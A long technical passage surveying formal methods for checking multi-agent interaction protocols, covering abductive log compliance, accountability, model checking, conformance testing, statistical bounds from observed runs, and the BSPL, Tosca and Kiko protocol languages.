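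### Filling gaps in a log

Sometimes an event happens and nobody reports it. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) uses SCIFF to check logs that are missing whole events, or the names or times of events. SCIFF already forms hypotheses about what should happen, and here it also forms hypotheses about what happened but was not logged.

The example is a simplified procedure for obtaining a permit of stay in Italy. EU citizens who stay for up to 30 days only declare their presence. Those who stay longer get an identity certificate and present it. Everyone else fills in documents, has them checked, presents them and receives a certificate. All three routes begin with the person's arrival and end with the permit.

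Suppose a log records a person's arrival, the issue of an identity certificate at an unknown time, and the issue of the permit. The log breaks the procedure because it doesn't show anyone presenting the certificate. SCIFF can repair it by assuming that the person got the certificate after arriving and presented it before the permit was issued. Chesani and colleagues call such a log conditionally compliant. A log is strongly compliant if it needs no assumptions, and non-compliant if no assumptions can repair it. A log that contains both an identity certificate and a check of documents is non-compliant, because these steps belong to different routes.

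Conditional compliance means that the log is consistent with at least one correct run. It provides no evidence that the missing steps took place. Suppose deliveries are not always recorded, and the log of the book purchase ends with the payment. SCIFF could then assume a delivery on day 7, and the verdict would be the same even if the seller had kept the money and sent nothing.

The verdict also depends on information outside the log. An analyst labels each activity as always, never or possibly observable. If presenting a certificate is always observable, the lack of a record proves a violation, and the log that was conditionally compliant becomes non-compliant. Without labels, SCIFF treats every activity as possibly observable, so even a log containing only an arrival would be conditionally compliant.

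Good labels also save time. Chesani and colleagues tested the method on the admission procedure of a university in Frankfurt, with 29 activities and an added loop. They gave it 15 recorded events and allowed reconstructed runs of up to 32 events. With no labels, SCIFF took 683 seconds to find one acceptable completion and almost four hours to find all 36. With about half the activities labelled as always or never observable, it found one in less than a second. The labels help because SCIFF must explore two branches for every possibly observable activity that could match a recorded event, one in which they match and one in which the activity went unrecorded.

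### Protocols under which someone is always responsible

Even a complete and correctly ordered history may not show who is at fault. A violated expectation has no debtor, and when a rule offers alternatives, each party may point to the one that another party failed to fulfil. Gavanelli, Alberti and Lamma, in *Accountable Protocols in Abductive Logic Programming*, give an example in which Alice asks a question and the rule requires Bob and John to give the same answer:

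```
H(ask by Alice)  →  E(yes by Bob) ∧ E(yes by John)
                 ∨  E(no by Bob)  ∧ E(no by John)
```

Bob answers yes and John answers no. The history violates the protocol, but each can say that the other gave the wrong answer.

Gavanelli and colleagues turn such excuses into a definition. A violation answer is a consistent set of expectations that satisfies the rules but that the history does not completely fulfil. An agent can excuse itself if there is a violation answer in which it has fulfilled every expectation about its own behaviour. An agent that has no such excuse is indicted:

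```
indicted agents  =  the agents with an unfulfilled expectation
                    in every violation answer
```

A protocol is accountable if every history that violates it leaves at least one agent indicted. The rule about equal answers is not accountable, because Bob has an excuse in one violation answer and John has an excuse in the other.

A published protocol for sealed-bid auctions had the same defect. One of its rules requires that after a bid, either someone else bids more or the auctioneer declares that bid the winner. Gavanelli and colleagues wrote a program that generates histories of increasing length and looks for violations without an indicted agent. In 0.048 seconds it found such a violation, in which the auctioneer opens the auction, one bidder bids, and nothing else happens. The auctioneer could argue that another bidder should have bid more. The designer added a rule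 that the auctioneer must always declare some winner once there is a bid. The program then found no such violations in histories of up to four events, but ran out of time at five.

Designers can avoid this search by writing rules in a restricted form. Gavanelli and colleagues call a protocol consequential if the conditions of each rule refer only to what has or has not happened, and the rule's expectations concern a single agent named in one of the recorded events. They prove that every consequential protocol is accountable. Of 11 protocols previously published for SCIFF, nine had this form, although their designers had not aimed for it. The other two, both auctions, were not accountable.

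The three original rules for the book purchase also have this form. Only the buyer can fulfil the expectation of payment, and only the seller can fulfil the expectation of delivery, so the seller is responsible for the late parcel. Reaching this conclusion requires knowing the whole history and being certain who performed each action, and Gavanelli and colleagues assume both. An accountable protocol therefore does not help a fish-market bidder who has seen only half the messages.

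The version of rule 2 that lets the buyer release the seller breaks the restriction, because it expects either a delivery by the seller or a release by the buyer. If neither happens, the seller can reply that the buyer should have released it, and neither is identified as responsible. The designer can fix this by moving the release into the rule's conditions, so that the rule expects a delivery only if the buyer has paid and has *not* released the seller. The rule then concerns the seller alone. However, the verdict comes later, because SCIFF waits until the history has closed before applying conditions about events that did not happen. The operator would have to wait until the end of the log to report the seller, instead of doing so on day 9.

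## What can be proved before agents run and what only watching can show

With a complete log, the marketplace operator can hold the seller responsible for a late book. But the log covers only past orders, so a customer can't use it to prove that the next book will arrive on time. To prove anything about future orders, somebody has to examine the seller's program, or at least a description of it.

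Guerin and Pitt (2003), in *Verification and Compliance Testing*, consider agents that make legally binding contracts in electronic markets. They ask what an examiner can verify from the agents' internals, from their observable behaviour and from the norms they should follow. Chesani presents their classification as three tasks:

| Task | What the examiner needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that an agent will always comply | The agent's program or a model of it | Before the agent runs |
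| Check that an agent has complied so far | A record of its behaviour | During the run or afterwards |
| Prove that a protocol guarantees some property if everyone complies | The protocol | Before any agent runs |

SOCS-SI and the other monitors described so far check whether agents have complied. Proofs about agents and protocols cover every possible run, which a record of past events never does. But a proof about an agent assumes that the agent runs the program examined, and a proof about a protocol assumes that everyone complies.

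### Examining the program

A model checker searches all the states that a formal model can reach and tests whether a property holds. *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) describes MABLE, a programming language for agents that they designed for this purpose. Its syntax resembles C's, but each agent also has a store of beliefs, desires and intentions. The programmer adds claims about the system in a logic that can express "always" and "eventually". A compiler translates the program and the claims for SPIN, an existing model checker, which checks every possible computation. If a claim fails in one of them, MABLE reports that computation as a counterexample.

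Their first case study tests FIPA's sincerity condition, which an outsider cannot check from a log. Two agents start with three beliefs each. Each agent picks one of its beliefs arbitrarily and sends it to the other in an *inform*. One of the first agent's beliefs is that *a* equals 10, and the claim about it is, in words:

```
always:  agent1 is about to send inform(a = 10)  →  agent1 believes a = 10
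```

MABLE confirms this claim. Wooldridge and colleagues then deleted the line that gives the agent the belief, and the claim failed, although the agent could still send the message. Both versions of the program can send the same messages.

The test works because MABLE defines a belief as an entry in the agent's belief store. Singh had considered this definition in the example of Avi and objected that most practical agents have no such store. A company that writes its own agents in MABLE can ignore this objection, but it matters to a buyer dealing with an unknown seller. The claim also leaves out half of FIPA's definition, the condition about what the receiver already believes.

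The search requires a small, closed system. A MABLE program must have finitely many states and cannot take input from outside while it runs, so the programmer must write the environment as another agent. Wooldridge and colleagues considered Java-style objects but rejected them because modelling them would almost certainly have produced too many states to check. Their second case study, a contract net with one manager and two bidders, has about 250 lines of code.

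Most agents are written in other languages. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues therefore built the Agent Infrastructure Layer, described in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, a set of Java classes for writing interpreters for many agent languages. Their model checker, AJPF, extends Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program on a virtual machine that can go back and try every order in which parallel threads might run. AJPF can check a system whose agents use different languages, as long as the examiner has every agent's code.

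One test checked that an agent would eventually pick up an object. Java PathFinder alone visited 11,080 states and took 7 minutes and 3 seconds, while AJPF visited 11 states and took 4 seconds. Bordini and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 150 times, but these figures give about 100. AJPF saves most of this work by treating long stretches of the program as single steps, and it inspects an agent only after a full round of its reasoning. It can therefore miss a condition that holds only briefly during a round, so users have to choose properties that do not depend on such moments.

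Designers also have to state the right property. In another example, one agent asks a second to pick up an object, and AJPF proves that the first agent will eventually *believe* that the object has been picked up. A program could satisfy this property even if the object were still on the floor. The property language has an operator for facts about the environment, so a designer can instead specify that the object has been picked up, but the proof then depends on how accurately the designer has modelled the environment.

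Suppose the bookseller handed over its program, and an examiner tried to prove that every paid order arrives within five days. If the model includes warehouse faults, the checker will find a run in which the parcel is late, and if it leaves them out, the proof may succeed but won't cover days when a fault occurs. The checker would be more useful against a program that puts small orders last, because it could find the sequence of orders that delays the book. The buyer would still need some assurance that the seller still runs the program it disclosed.

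### Testing a declared interface

A seller that keeps its program secret may still be willing to publish which messages it sends and accepts in each situation. Chesani calls such a description a behavioural interface. The AlLoWS framework, which Chesani developed with colleagues, uses it for a-priori conformance testing, which checks whether an agent will fit into a system before it joins. The hope is that companies can buy agents off the shelf, test them against an existing protocol and add those that pass.

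The interface and the protocol are both sets of SCIFF rules. Interface rules about the agent's own messages describe what it may send, and rules about other agents' messages describe what it can understand. The test first generates histories, assuming that the agent behaves as its interface describes and that all other agents follow the protocol. SCIFF then checks each history against both sets of rules. An agent is feebly conformant if every history fulfils all the expectations from both sets. It is strongly conformant if the protocol also includes an expectation for every message the agent sends, and the interface includes one for every message the agent receives. An agent that sends an unexpected acknowledgement after each answer would be feebly but not strongly conformant.

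Chesani tried the method on small cases that Baldoni and colleagues had devised, in which one message calls for a reply:

| Protocol | Agent's interface | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The partner replies with A | The agent accepts A or B | Conformant |
| The partner replies with A or B | The agent accepts only A | Not conformant |
| The agent must reply with A | The agent may reply with A or B | Not conformant |
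| The agent may reply with A or B | The agent always replies with A | Conformant |

An agent can thus safely accept more kinds of message than the protocol requires, and send fewer kinds than it allows.

The timing of an agent's private choice can also matter. Suppose the protocol lets the partner finish an exchange with either A or B, but the agent decides in advance which one to wait for. If it chooses A and B arrives, it gets stuck, so the test rejects it. If the agent sends the last message instead, deciding early does no harm, and the test accepts it. An observer watching the agent that waits might see many successful exchanges before its choice and the partner's message failed to match.

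A successful test shows only that the interface fits the protocol. The program may still differ from the interface, which is the vendor's description of a program nobody else has seen. But once the interface is published, an observer can check the agent's messages against it as well as against the protocol. A message that the interface rules out proves that the vendor's description was wrong.

### Proving properties of the protocol

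If a protocol is faulty, agents can follow every rule and still end up with a bad result. To search for such faults, Chesani extended SCIFF into g-SCIFF ("generative" SCIFF). SCIFF takes the recorded events as given and forms hypotheses about what should happen. g-SCIFF has no record and treats the events as hypotheses too. When an expectation is pending and no event matches it, g-SCIFF assumes that the expected event happened, so it can build a complete history that follows the rules. To test a property, the designer asks for a counterexample, which is a history that follows the rules but lacks the property.

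Chesani tested g-SCIFF on the Needham-Schroeder protocol, with which two parties prove their identities to each other. Each party has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages for it, and a private key, which it needs to decrypt them. Each also makes up a secret number, called a nonce. The core of the protocol consists of three messages:

```
1.  A → B:  A's nonce and A's name, encrypted for B
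2.  B → A:  A's nonce and B's nonce, encrypted for A
3.  A → B:  B's nonce, encrypted for B
```

Only B can decrypt the first message, so when A gets its own nonce back, it concludes that it is talking to B. The third message is meant to prove A's identity to B in the same way.

The computer scientist Gavin Lowe found an attack on this protocol. Suppose A starts a conversation with a dishonest party, I. I decrypts A's nonce, encrypts it for B and sends it under A's name. B replies with both nonces, encrypted for A. I can't read this reply but forwards it to A, who takes it for I's answer and returns B's nonce, encrypted for I. I decrypts the nonce and sends it to B, who wrongly concludes that it is talking to A.

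The rules that Chesani gave g-SCIFF prevent anyone from guessing a nonce or decrypting a message meant for someone else. Given a query for a history in which B wrongly trusts that it is talking to A, g-SCIFF produced the six messages of Lowe's attack. The query specified who played which part and, to speed up the search, described two of the six messages and their times, so the test shows only that g-SCIFF can reconstruct a known attack. In that history, A's conversation with I and I's conversation with B both follow the protocol, so a monitor that checked only the protocol's rules would report no violation.

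The other test used a version of NetBill in which a server transfers the money. It checked whether the merchant receives the payment if and only if the customer receives both the encrypted goods and the receipt with the key. g-SCIFF found no counterexample. When Chesani removed the rule that a receipt must follow the server's confirmation of payment, g-SCIFF generated a run in which the customer pays but never receives the key, so the property depends on that rule.

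A counterexample from g-SCIFF is stronger evidence than a failed search. Chesani proves, under some restrictions on variables, that the histories it generates do follow the rules. There is no matching proof that it will find a counterexample whenever one exists, and Chesani concludes only that the NetBill property is "likely to hold". (The queries as printed also contain a slip. They include the case of a payment without a delivery twice and omit the case of a payment without a receipt, although the counterexample is of the second type.)

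Chesani concedes that specialised tools for security protocols are much faster than g-SCIFF, but g-SCIFF can use the same rules as the monitor. If a designer has proved that every compliant history has a property, then any history without it must contain a violation, which a monitor may be able to detect. For example, a NetBill customer would either get the key or have grounds for a complaint.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) applies similar methods to payments by agents, using Tamarin, a prover for security protocols. Tamarin does not propose properties to check, so its proofs cover only those that somebody thought to state. The analysis therefore derives each property from a protocol's official specification, schemas and examples before checking it. If a counterexample suggests a new property, that property has to go through the same process separately, so that the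 counterexample is not both the reason for the property and the evidence against the protocol.

### Model checking commitments

Designers can also use model checkers on commitment protocols. Earlier researchers translated each commitment into a variable or process that a standard tool such as SPIN could handle. El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues (2011) argue in *On the Verification of Social Commitments and Time* that such translations are prone to error and do not capture the full meaning of commitments. They added operators for a commitment, its fulfilment and its violation to a temporal logic, built these operators into the model checker MCMAS and applied it to NetBill.

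The main practical difficulty is the number of states. If one purchase can be in 5 states, two independent purchases can be in 25 combinations of states, and 22 purchases in 5²², or about 2.4 quadrillion. No program could visit these one at a time. MCMAS instead represents sets of states by logical formulas, which it stores as diagrams. It computes the set of states in which a property holds and checks whether this set contains all the initial states. If the system is regular, the diagram for a set can be small even when the set is enormous. El Menshawy and colleagues note that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the diagrams also grow with the model.

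Their definition of a commitment is further from the public one than it looks. As in Wooldridge's definition of knowledge, it depends on the agents' local states. A debtor *i* is committed to a creditor *j* to bring about φ if at least one state is accessible from the present state *w*, and φ is true in all the accessible ones. A state *w′* is accessible if there is some state *w″*, different from *w*, for which:

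```
i has the same local state in w, w′ and w″
j has the same local state in w′ and w″
```

For any *w′* other than *w*, one can choose *w′* itself as *w″*, which makes the line about the creditor automatically true. The creditor therefore affects only whether *w* is accessible from itself. The remaining condition is close to saying that the debtor knows φ, and El Menshawy and colleagues prove that they can reduce their checking problem to one in a logic of knowledge.

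Read literally, the definition can commit a seller to things it never promised. Suppose the seller's local state fixes its price at $12, and at least one other state of the system looks the same to the seller. The definition then counts the seller as committed to the price being $12, even if it has sent no quote. The tool's results therefore depend on whether the designer has chosen local states that match the agents' real obligations, and an outside observer can't see those states.

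A log alone also cannot establish a violation, because the definition requires that the commitment held at some earlier state and that no state before or after the present one fulfils it. A model checker can search all the later states because they are already in the model, whereas an observer has to wait for them to occur.

### Verdicts on an unfinished history

Venkatraman and Singh also use model checking, but they build the model from the messages of an actual run, as in the fish market, and check whether that run follows the protocol. A violation shows that the system does not satisfy the protocol, but agents that comply in one run might still act wrongly in other circumstances. Venkatraman and Singh conclude that observing runs can falsify the correctness of the agents' construction but cannot verify it. No number of good runs can prove that an agent always complies, because that claim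 covers every possible run.

A similar problem arises within a single run, because a monitor reads the history before it is complete. It can give one of three verdicts on a rule:

- **Violated:** no continuation of the history can satisfy the rule.
- **Satisfied:** every continuation satisfies the rule.
- **Undecided:** some continuations satisfy the rule and others do not.

Which verdicts are possible depends on how the designer has worded the rule:

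| Rule | Can a finite history show a violation? | Can it show satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|
| The seller never withdraws an accepted quote | Yes, if the seller withdraws one | No, as long as the interaction can continue |
| The seller eventually delivers this book | No | Yes, when the book arrives |
| The seller delivers this book by day 8 | Yes, at the end of day 8 | Yes, if the book arrives by then |
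| A delivery eventually follows every payment | No | No |
| A delivery follows every payment within five days | Yes, after five days without a delivery | No, as long as new payments are possible |

The rule against withdrawals is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. An agent that breaks such a rule does so at a definite point in the history. "The seller eventually delivers this book" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Without a deadline, no finite history can show a violation of it. The rule that a delivery eventually follows every payment is the least useful to a monitor, because no finite history can show whether it was kept or broken. Another customer may always pay later, and a book that has been paid for may still arrive.

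A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. The bad event is then the end of day 8 without a delivery, which an observer with a reliable clock can detect. NetBill also needs a deadline. Chesani's rule requires the receipt to come after the server confirms payment but sets no time limit, so if the merchant never sends the key, a monitor will report a pending expectation until someone closes the history. A one-hour limit would let the customer complain of a violation, but a merchant whose receipt took 61 minutes because of a slow network would also violate the rule.

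A model checker has less need for deadlines. In a model with finitely many states, a run that goes on forever must return to an earlier state. The checker can therefore refute "the seller eventually delivers" by finding a loop that the program could repeat forever without delivering, and AJPF searches for such loops. A buyer who has received the message "Your order is being processed" ten times may suspect such a loop, but the messages don't show whether the seller's program has returned to an earlier state or is about to send the book.

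Chesani also uses "liveness" in a weaker sense. g-SCIFF proves a liveness property by finding one way to continue a history so that the good outcome occurs. This shows that the agents can still get out of a bad situation, but not that they will. For example, if a NetBill merchant stops responding to a customer, such a continuation exists because the merchant could still send the receipt.

El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues, in *Computational logics and verification techniques of multi-agent commitments*, distinguish between using run-time checks to identify, after a protocol ends, the agents that did not comply and using them to track the state of commitments while it runs. An undecided verdict doesn't help assign blame, but it is useful for tracking because a buyer on day 5 can see that the seller still owes the book and has three days left.

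### What 300 clean runs establish

Good runs cannot prove that a seller will always comply, but they can limit how often it is likely to fail. Suppose the operator has observed 300 purchases from one seller without a violation. Assume that each purchase has the same probability *p* of a violation, independently of the others. The probability of 300 clean purchases is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

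```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099
```

The bound is therefore about 1%. A seller with a higher violation rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. The bound after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*, so the operator would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower it to 0.1%. A single late parcel among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6% and disprove the claim that the seller always complies.

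Even a 1% rate may be too high, since a seller with 10,000 orders a month would have 100 late parcels. A seller late half as often would still have about a 22% chance of passing a check of this size. The bound also covers only how often violations happen, not how much harm they do.

Purchases are often not independent. If all 300 orders went through the same warehouse in the same week, one working conveyor belt may explain all 300 on-time deliveries. In the extreme case, where the parcels are either all on time or all late, the 300 purchases amount to a single observation. The upper bound is then 95%, and the operator learns almost nothing from it.

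The probability can also change. The seller whose program puts small orders last whenever a larger one comes in could deliver 300 books on time in a quiet month, but in December, when large orders arrive every day, it could deliver nearly every book late. Its program would be the same in both months, but the operator's sample from the quiet month would include none of the large orders that cause the delays. A seller could also deliver cheap books reliably until it had a good reputation, then take payment for something expensive and send nothing.

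The bound fails completely if the seller can tell when someone is watching. Suppose the marketplace tests its sellers by placing orders from an account that they can recognise, and these make up 10% of a seller's orders. After 300 clean test purchases, the bound on the violation rate for tests is 1%. The tests provide no information about the other 90% of orders, all of which could be late, so the bound on the overall rate is:

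```
0.1 × 1%  +  0.9 × 100%  =  90.1%
```

More test purchases would not help, since the bound can never fall below 90%. An examiner with the program might find the line that recognises the test account. Without the program, the operator can record every purchase and, after the seller has acted, choose at random which ones to check. The seller then cannot treat the checked purchases differently. Random selection also deals with the warehouse problem, because clusters of late parcels don't matter if each order is equally likely to be sampled. If 300 purchases sampled this way are clean, the operator can again put the bound at about 1%, but only for purchases recorded in that period. If the seller then installs a new version of its program, the operator has to start counting again from zero.

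## Protocols defined by the information in messages

The operator checks a sample of past purchases, and so learns of violations only after they have happened. An agent that wants to comply must decide whether it may send a message before sending it, using only its own history. This can make rules about the order of events hard to follow. For example, if the rule is "*paid* before *sent*", the seller may not know whether a customer who pays through a bank has paid yet.

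*Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming* (Singh, 2011) proposed BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, which has no rules about message order. A designer specifies only what information each message carries and whether the sender must already have it.

### The book purchase in BSPL

A BSPL protocol consists of roles, messages and parameters. A parameter is a named piece of information, such as a price. In each message that uses a parameter, the designer gives it one of three labels:

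```
in    the sender must already know the value from another message
out   the sender must not know a value yet, and supplies one here
nil   the sender must not know a value, and does not supply one
```

One or more parameters form the key, which identifies a single run of the protocol, as an order number does. Within a run, each parameter can have only one value, and that value never changes. The book purchase can be written like this:

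```
Book Purchase {
  roles Buyer, Seller
  parameters out ID key, out book, out price, out outcome

  Seller → Buyer:  quote   [out ID, out book, out price]
  Buyer → Seller:  accept  [in ID, in book, in price, out acceptance, out decision]
  Buyer → Seller:  reject  [in ID, in book, in price, out decision, out outcome]
  Buyer → Seller:  pay     [in ID, in price, in acceptance, out payment]
  Seller → Buyer:  deliver [in ID, in book, in payment, out outcome]
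}
```

A run is complete once all four parameters in the third line have values. The order of the messages in the listing has no effect.

The buyer cannot accept before receiving the quote, because the buyer must know the price to send *accept*, and only *quote* supplies it. The buyer cannot both accept and reject, because both messages supply *decision*. After sending one of them, the buyer knows the decision and cannot supply it again.

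The parameter *acceptance* ensures that only a buyer who has accepted can pay. If the designer left it out and made *pay* depend on *decision* instead, a buyer could reject the book and then pay for it, because a rejection also supplies a decision. If the payment reached the seller before the rejection, the seller could deliver, and the run would have two outcomes.

Before sending a message, an agent checks it against its own history of that run. It can receive messages in any order. If the payment arrives before the acceptance, even though it was sent later, the seller can deliver at once.

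A key can also have several parts. In Singh's insurance example, the policy number and the claim together form the key, so one policy can cover any number of claims, each with its own response.

### Safety and liveness of a BSPL protocol

Safety and liveness have narrower meanings here than in general. In *Semantics and Verification of Information-Based Protocols*, Singh (2012) calls a protocol safe if no parameter can get two values in the same run, and live if the agents can still complete the run whatever messages they have sent so far.

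The version of the book purchase in which a buyer can reject and then pay is not safe. Singh gives a simpler example. After a buyer places an order, the buyer may cancel it and the seller may send the goods. Both messages supply *outcome*. If they cross, the run has two outcomes even though each agent has obeyed its local check. Bookie and Alice had the same problem with the cancelled offer. A protocol avoids it if one agent makes an earlier choice that rules out one of the two messages. In the book purchase, *reject* and *deliver* both supply *outcome*, but delivery requires acceptance, and the buyer alone chooses between accepting and rejecting.

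To illustrate liveness, Singh takes a purchase protocol with a separate shipper and deletes the message that gives the shipper the address. The buyer can still complete a run by rejecting the quote. But if the buyer accepts, the shipper can never deliver, so the protocol is not live. Even a live protocol does not guarantee that a run will finish, because BSPL never requires an agent to send anything.

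Singh's verifier translates the protocol into logical clauses, such as "either the seller never sends a quote, or it already knew the item". If C stands for all these clauses together, the tests are roughly:

```
Safe:  no solution for    C ∧ agents send two messages that supply
                              the same parameter

Live:  a solution for     C ∧ every public parameter gets a value
       no solution for    C ∧ agents have sent everything they can,
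                              every message has arrived, and some
                              public parameter still has no value
```

A SAT solver then searches for truth values that satisfy all the clauses. Singh's six-message purchase protocol needed 99 clauses and FIPA's request protocol needed 207, but Singh gives no running times.

### A filter between reasoning and messages

In *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, Chopra, Christie and Singh (2020) describe how an agent can apply such checks while it runs. They divide the agent into three parts. The reasoner makes the private decisions, for example by looking up a price list. The protocol filter keeps the agent's history and checks every message the reasoner tries to send. If a message breaks the protocol, the filter discards it and reports an exception to the reasoner. The meaning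 computer works out what the messages imply, such as which commitments are in force.

Two constraints make the filter possible. First, anyone must be able to determine from an agent's history alone whether the agent sent a message correctly, without considering its beliefs, future events, or events it has not seen. Second, receiving a correctly sent message must always be correct. Otherwise, an agent could enter a state the protocol does not allow merely because a message arrived early.

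Another constraint is that meaning must be based on social events. A social event is either the sending or receiving of a message, or something that follows from other social events. Changes inside an agent do not count, so a fault in the seller's warehouse changes nothing between the seller and the buyer. If the seller sends a message about the fault, that message is a social event, and the protocol can attach a consequence to it, such as a new delivery date. This constraint makes a design rule of Singh's argument against defining messages by mental states.

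The filter protects the seller from its own mistakes, but it gives the buyer little assurance, because it runs on the seller's computer and the seller can remove it. Chopra and colleagues simplify their account by assuming that agents send no incorrect messages even without a filter. An outsider can repeat the filter's checks, but only with the seller's complete history. An *out* or *nil* label requires that the sender did not already know the labelled value, so an agent could hide a violation by deleting a message it had received. If the agents use vector clocks, the timestamp on that agent's next message may expose the deletion.

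### How five languages handle the same purchases

In the same paper, Chopra and colleagues compare BSPL with four other protocol languages. In Scribble, a designer writes the whole conversation as a sequence of messages with choices and repetitions, and a tool derives a local version for each role. Trace-C and Trace-F use trace expressions, which define the permitted sequences of messages with operators for sequence, choice and interleaving. HAPN uses state machines nested inside each other. The comparison applies seven criteria, most of them through small trading scenarios:

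| Criterion | What the language must allow | Scribble | Trace-C | Trace-F | HAPN | BSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | Several runs at once | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Integrity | Consistent values within a run | No | No | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Social meaning | Reliable tracking of commitments | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Concurrency | Agents that send at the same time | No | No | No | No | Yes |
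| Extensibility | Agents that also follow other protocols | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Asynchrony | Senders that do not wait for receivers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unordered delivery | Messages that arrive in any order | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The test for concurrency is a purchase in which, once the buyer has made a request, the buyer may pay and the seller may ship in either order or at the same time. A trace expression treats this as a choice between "payment first" and "shipment first", so one agent must choose and the other must follow. If the buyer decides to wait for the shipment, the seller cannot know this and may wait for the payment, so neither acts. Trace-C and Trace-F therefore reject the protocol as impossible to carry out, and Scribble rejects its own version for the same reason. HAPN permits either order but not messages that cross, because it assumes that each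 message is sent and received at the same moment. In BSPL, payment and shipment each depend only on the request, so neither agent has to wait for the other.

To test extensibility, Chopra and colleagues use a seller that answers a buyer's price requests under one protocol while asking a provider about new products under another. The four other languages treat any message from outside a protocol as an error, as in a closed interaction model, so the seller violates both protocols by taking part in both.

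The four languages also handle several simultaneous price requests poorly, because their natural versions of the protocol require an answer to each request before the next one starts. Scribble also does not check whether values match across messages. If a buyer asks for figs and the seller offers jam under the same order number, the exchange passes Scribble's check because both messages contain text where text is expected. FIPA's conversation identifiers can separate runs, but Chopra and colleagues object that each developer must make sure nobody reuses an identifier, and that a single identifier cannot describe one-to-many relationships such as a policy and its claims.

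In the last scenario, the buyer sends an acceptance to the seller and then a payment instruction to the bank, which transfers the money to the seller. The transfer may arrive before the acceptance, even on the many networks that guarantee that messages from one sender to one receiver arrive in the order sent, because the two messages come from different senders. Trace-C and Trace-F reject the protocol. Scribble accepts it by hiding the transfer from the seller until the acceptance arrives, so the seller cannot act on money it has already received.

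BSPL meets every criterion, but the people who developed it and its extensions chose the criteria. They deliberately left out tools and ease of use, and they acknowledge that Scribble has implementations in popular languages such as Java and Python. The designers of HAPN tried writing protocols in BSPL and found it "more of a core calculus than a usable notation". Another group compared approaches for remote patient monitoring and found trace expressions clearly better for systems that adapt themselves. Still, two messages from different senders can arrive in either order on any ordinary network, so the failure in the bank scenario does not depend on which notation people prefer.

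In BSPL, values never change, so a seller that wants to revise a price within a run needs a protocol whose key includes a version number. The original language also had no way to send one message to several recipients, or to decide during a run who fills a role. *Splee* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2017) added both.

### Commitments over BSPL messages

All four messages in the late-book run pass BSPL's checks, including the delivery on day 9. A seller that took the money and sent nothing would also pass, since it would have sent no forbidden message. BSPL only determines which messages an agent may send, so determining what the agent owes requires commitments.

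*Tosca* combines BSPL with Cupid, a language that defines commitments as queries on a database of messages. The seller's commitment could look like this in Cupid:

```
commitment Delivery Seller to Buyer
  create     quote
  detach     pay[, accept + 4]
  discharge  deliver[, pay + 6]
```

The formal definition excludes the end of a time window, so when time is counted in whole days, the limits must be 4 and 6 to allow payment on day 4 and delivery on day 8. The delivery on day 9 falls outside the window, so the query reports a violation. Only messages with the same ID count towards the same commitment, so a book sent for one order cannot discharge the commitment for another.

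Each agent runs these queries on its own history, so the two parties can reach different answers. In one example, a customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money until the goods arrive. The customer concludes that the merchant now owes the goods, but the merchant has not seen the payment. Tosca automatically finds such gaps and adds messages to the protocol to close them. Here, it adds a message from the customer telling the merchant about the payment. For the shopkeeper who cannot see a courier's delivery, it adds a message from the shipper. Tosca is designed so that the debtor knows of every commitment that the creditor thinks is created, detached or violated, and the creditor knows of every commitment that the debtor thinks is discharged or expired.

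If the original protocol is safe and live, so is the extended one, and agents that disagree about a commitment can always reach agreement by sending further messages. But they may choose not to send them, and a merchant that never receives the forwarded message will not know that it owes anything. The guarantee also assumes that delays and differences between clocks do not change anyone's conclusions about deadlines. Designers can meet this assumption by making time limits about ten times longer than the largest expected delay or clock difference. On the internet, a deadline of five days is easily long enough, but one of a few milliseconds may not be.

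### Writing agents with Kiko

*Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) turns the filter into a tool for programmers. Software called an adapter uses the agent's history to work out which messages the agent may send, and presents each one as a form with the *in* parameters filled in and the *out* parameters blank. The programmer writes functions, called decision makers, that choose forms and fill in the blanks. When a quote arrives, for example, the buyer's adapter offers one form for buying and another for rejecting, and the decision maker might fill in the purchase form only if the price is below $20.

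A decision maker can fill in several forms at once, such as purchases for the best combination of gifts and rejections for everything else. The adapter sends the whole set or nothing. If a programmer mistakenly fills in both a purchase and a rejection for the same quote, neither goes out. The implementation uses UDP, an internet protocol that can lose messages or deliver them out of order. An agent can safely resend a lost message because receiving the same one twice changes nothing.

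Christie and colleagues prove that Kiko agents can reach only states that the protocol allows and that, if every message arrives, some set of decision makers can produce any run that the protocol allows. These theorems concern compliance, and a compliant agent can still make poor decisions. One example function in the paper is meant to buy from the cheapest of several sellers. As printed, it runs after every message sent or received, so if the quotes arrive one at a time, it buys from the first seller to answer, then from the second, and so on. Every purchase complies with the protocol. Kiko also lets programmers trigger decisions by their own events, so the function could wait until the quotes have arrived.

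The paper also adds a message for withdrawing a quote. The purchase message gets the parameter *nil rescinded*, so the buyer's adapter stops offering the purchase form once a withdrawal arrives. But *nil* tests only what the buyer knows, so a purchase sent just before the withdrawal arrives is still valid. The parties therefore need a priority rule, as Bookie and Alice did. The safety check would not detect this conflict, because the two messages supply different parameters.

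The adapter checks incoming messages less strictly than outgoing ones. As Christie and colleagues define the check, it rejects an incoming message whose values contradict the history but does not test whether the sender could have known those values. Under the book protocol, a dishonest buyer could make up an order ID and "accept" a price of $1 that nobody had quoted. The seller's history would contain nothing about that ID, so the adapter would not reject the message. Once the buyer paid $1, the adapter would offer the seller a delivery form. Only the seller can quote a price in this protocol, so the seller could detect the fraud from its own history, but the programmer would have to add that check.

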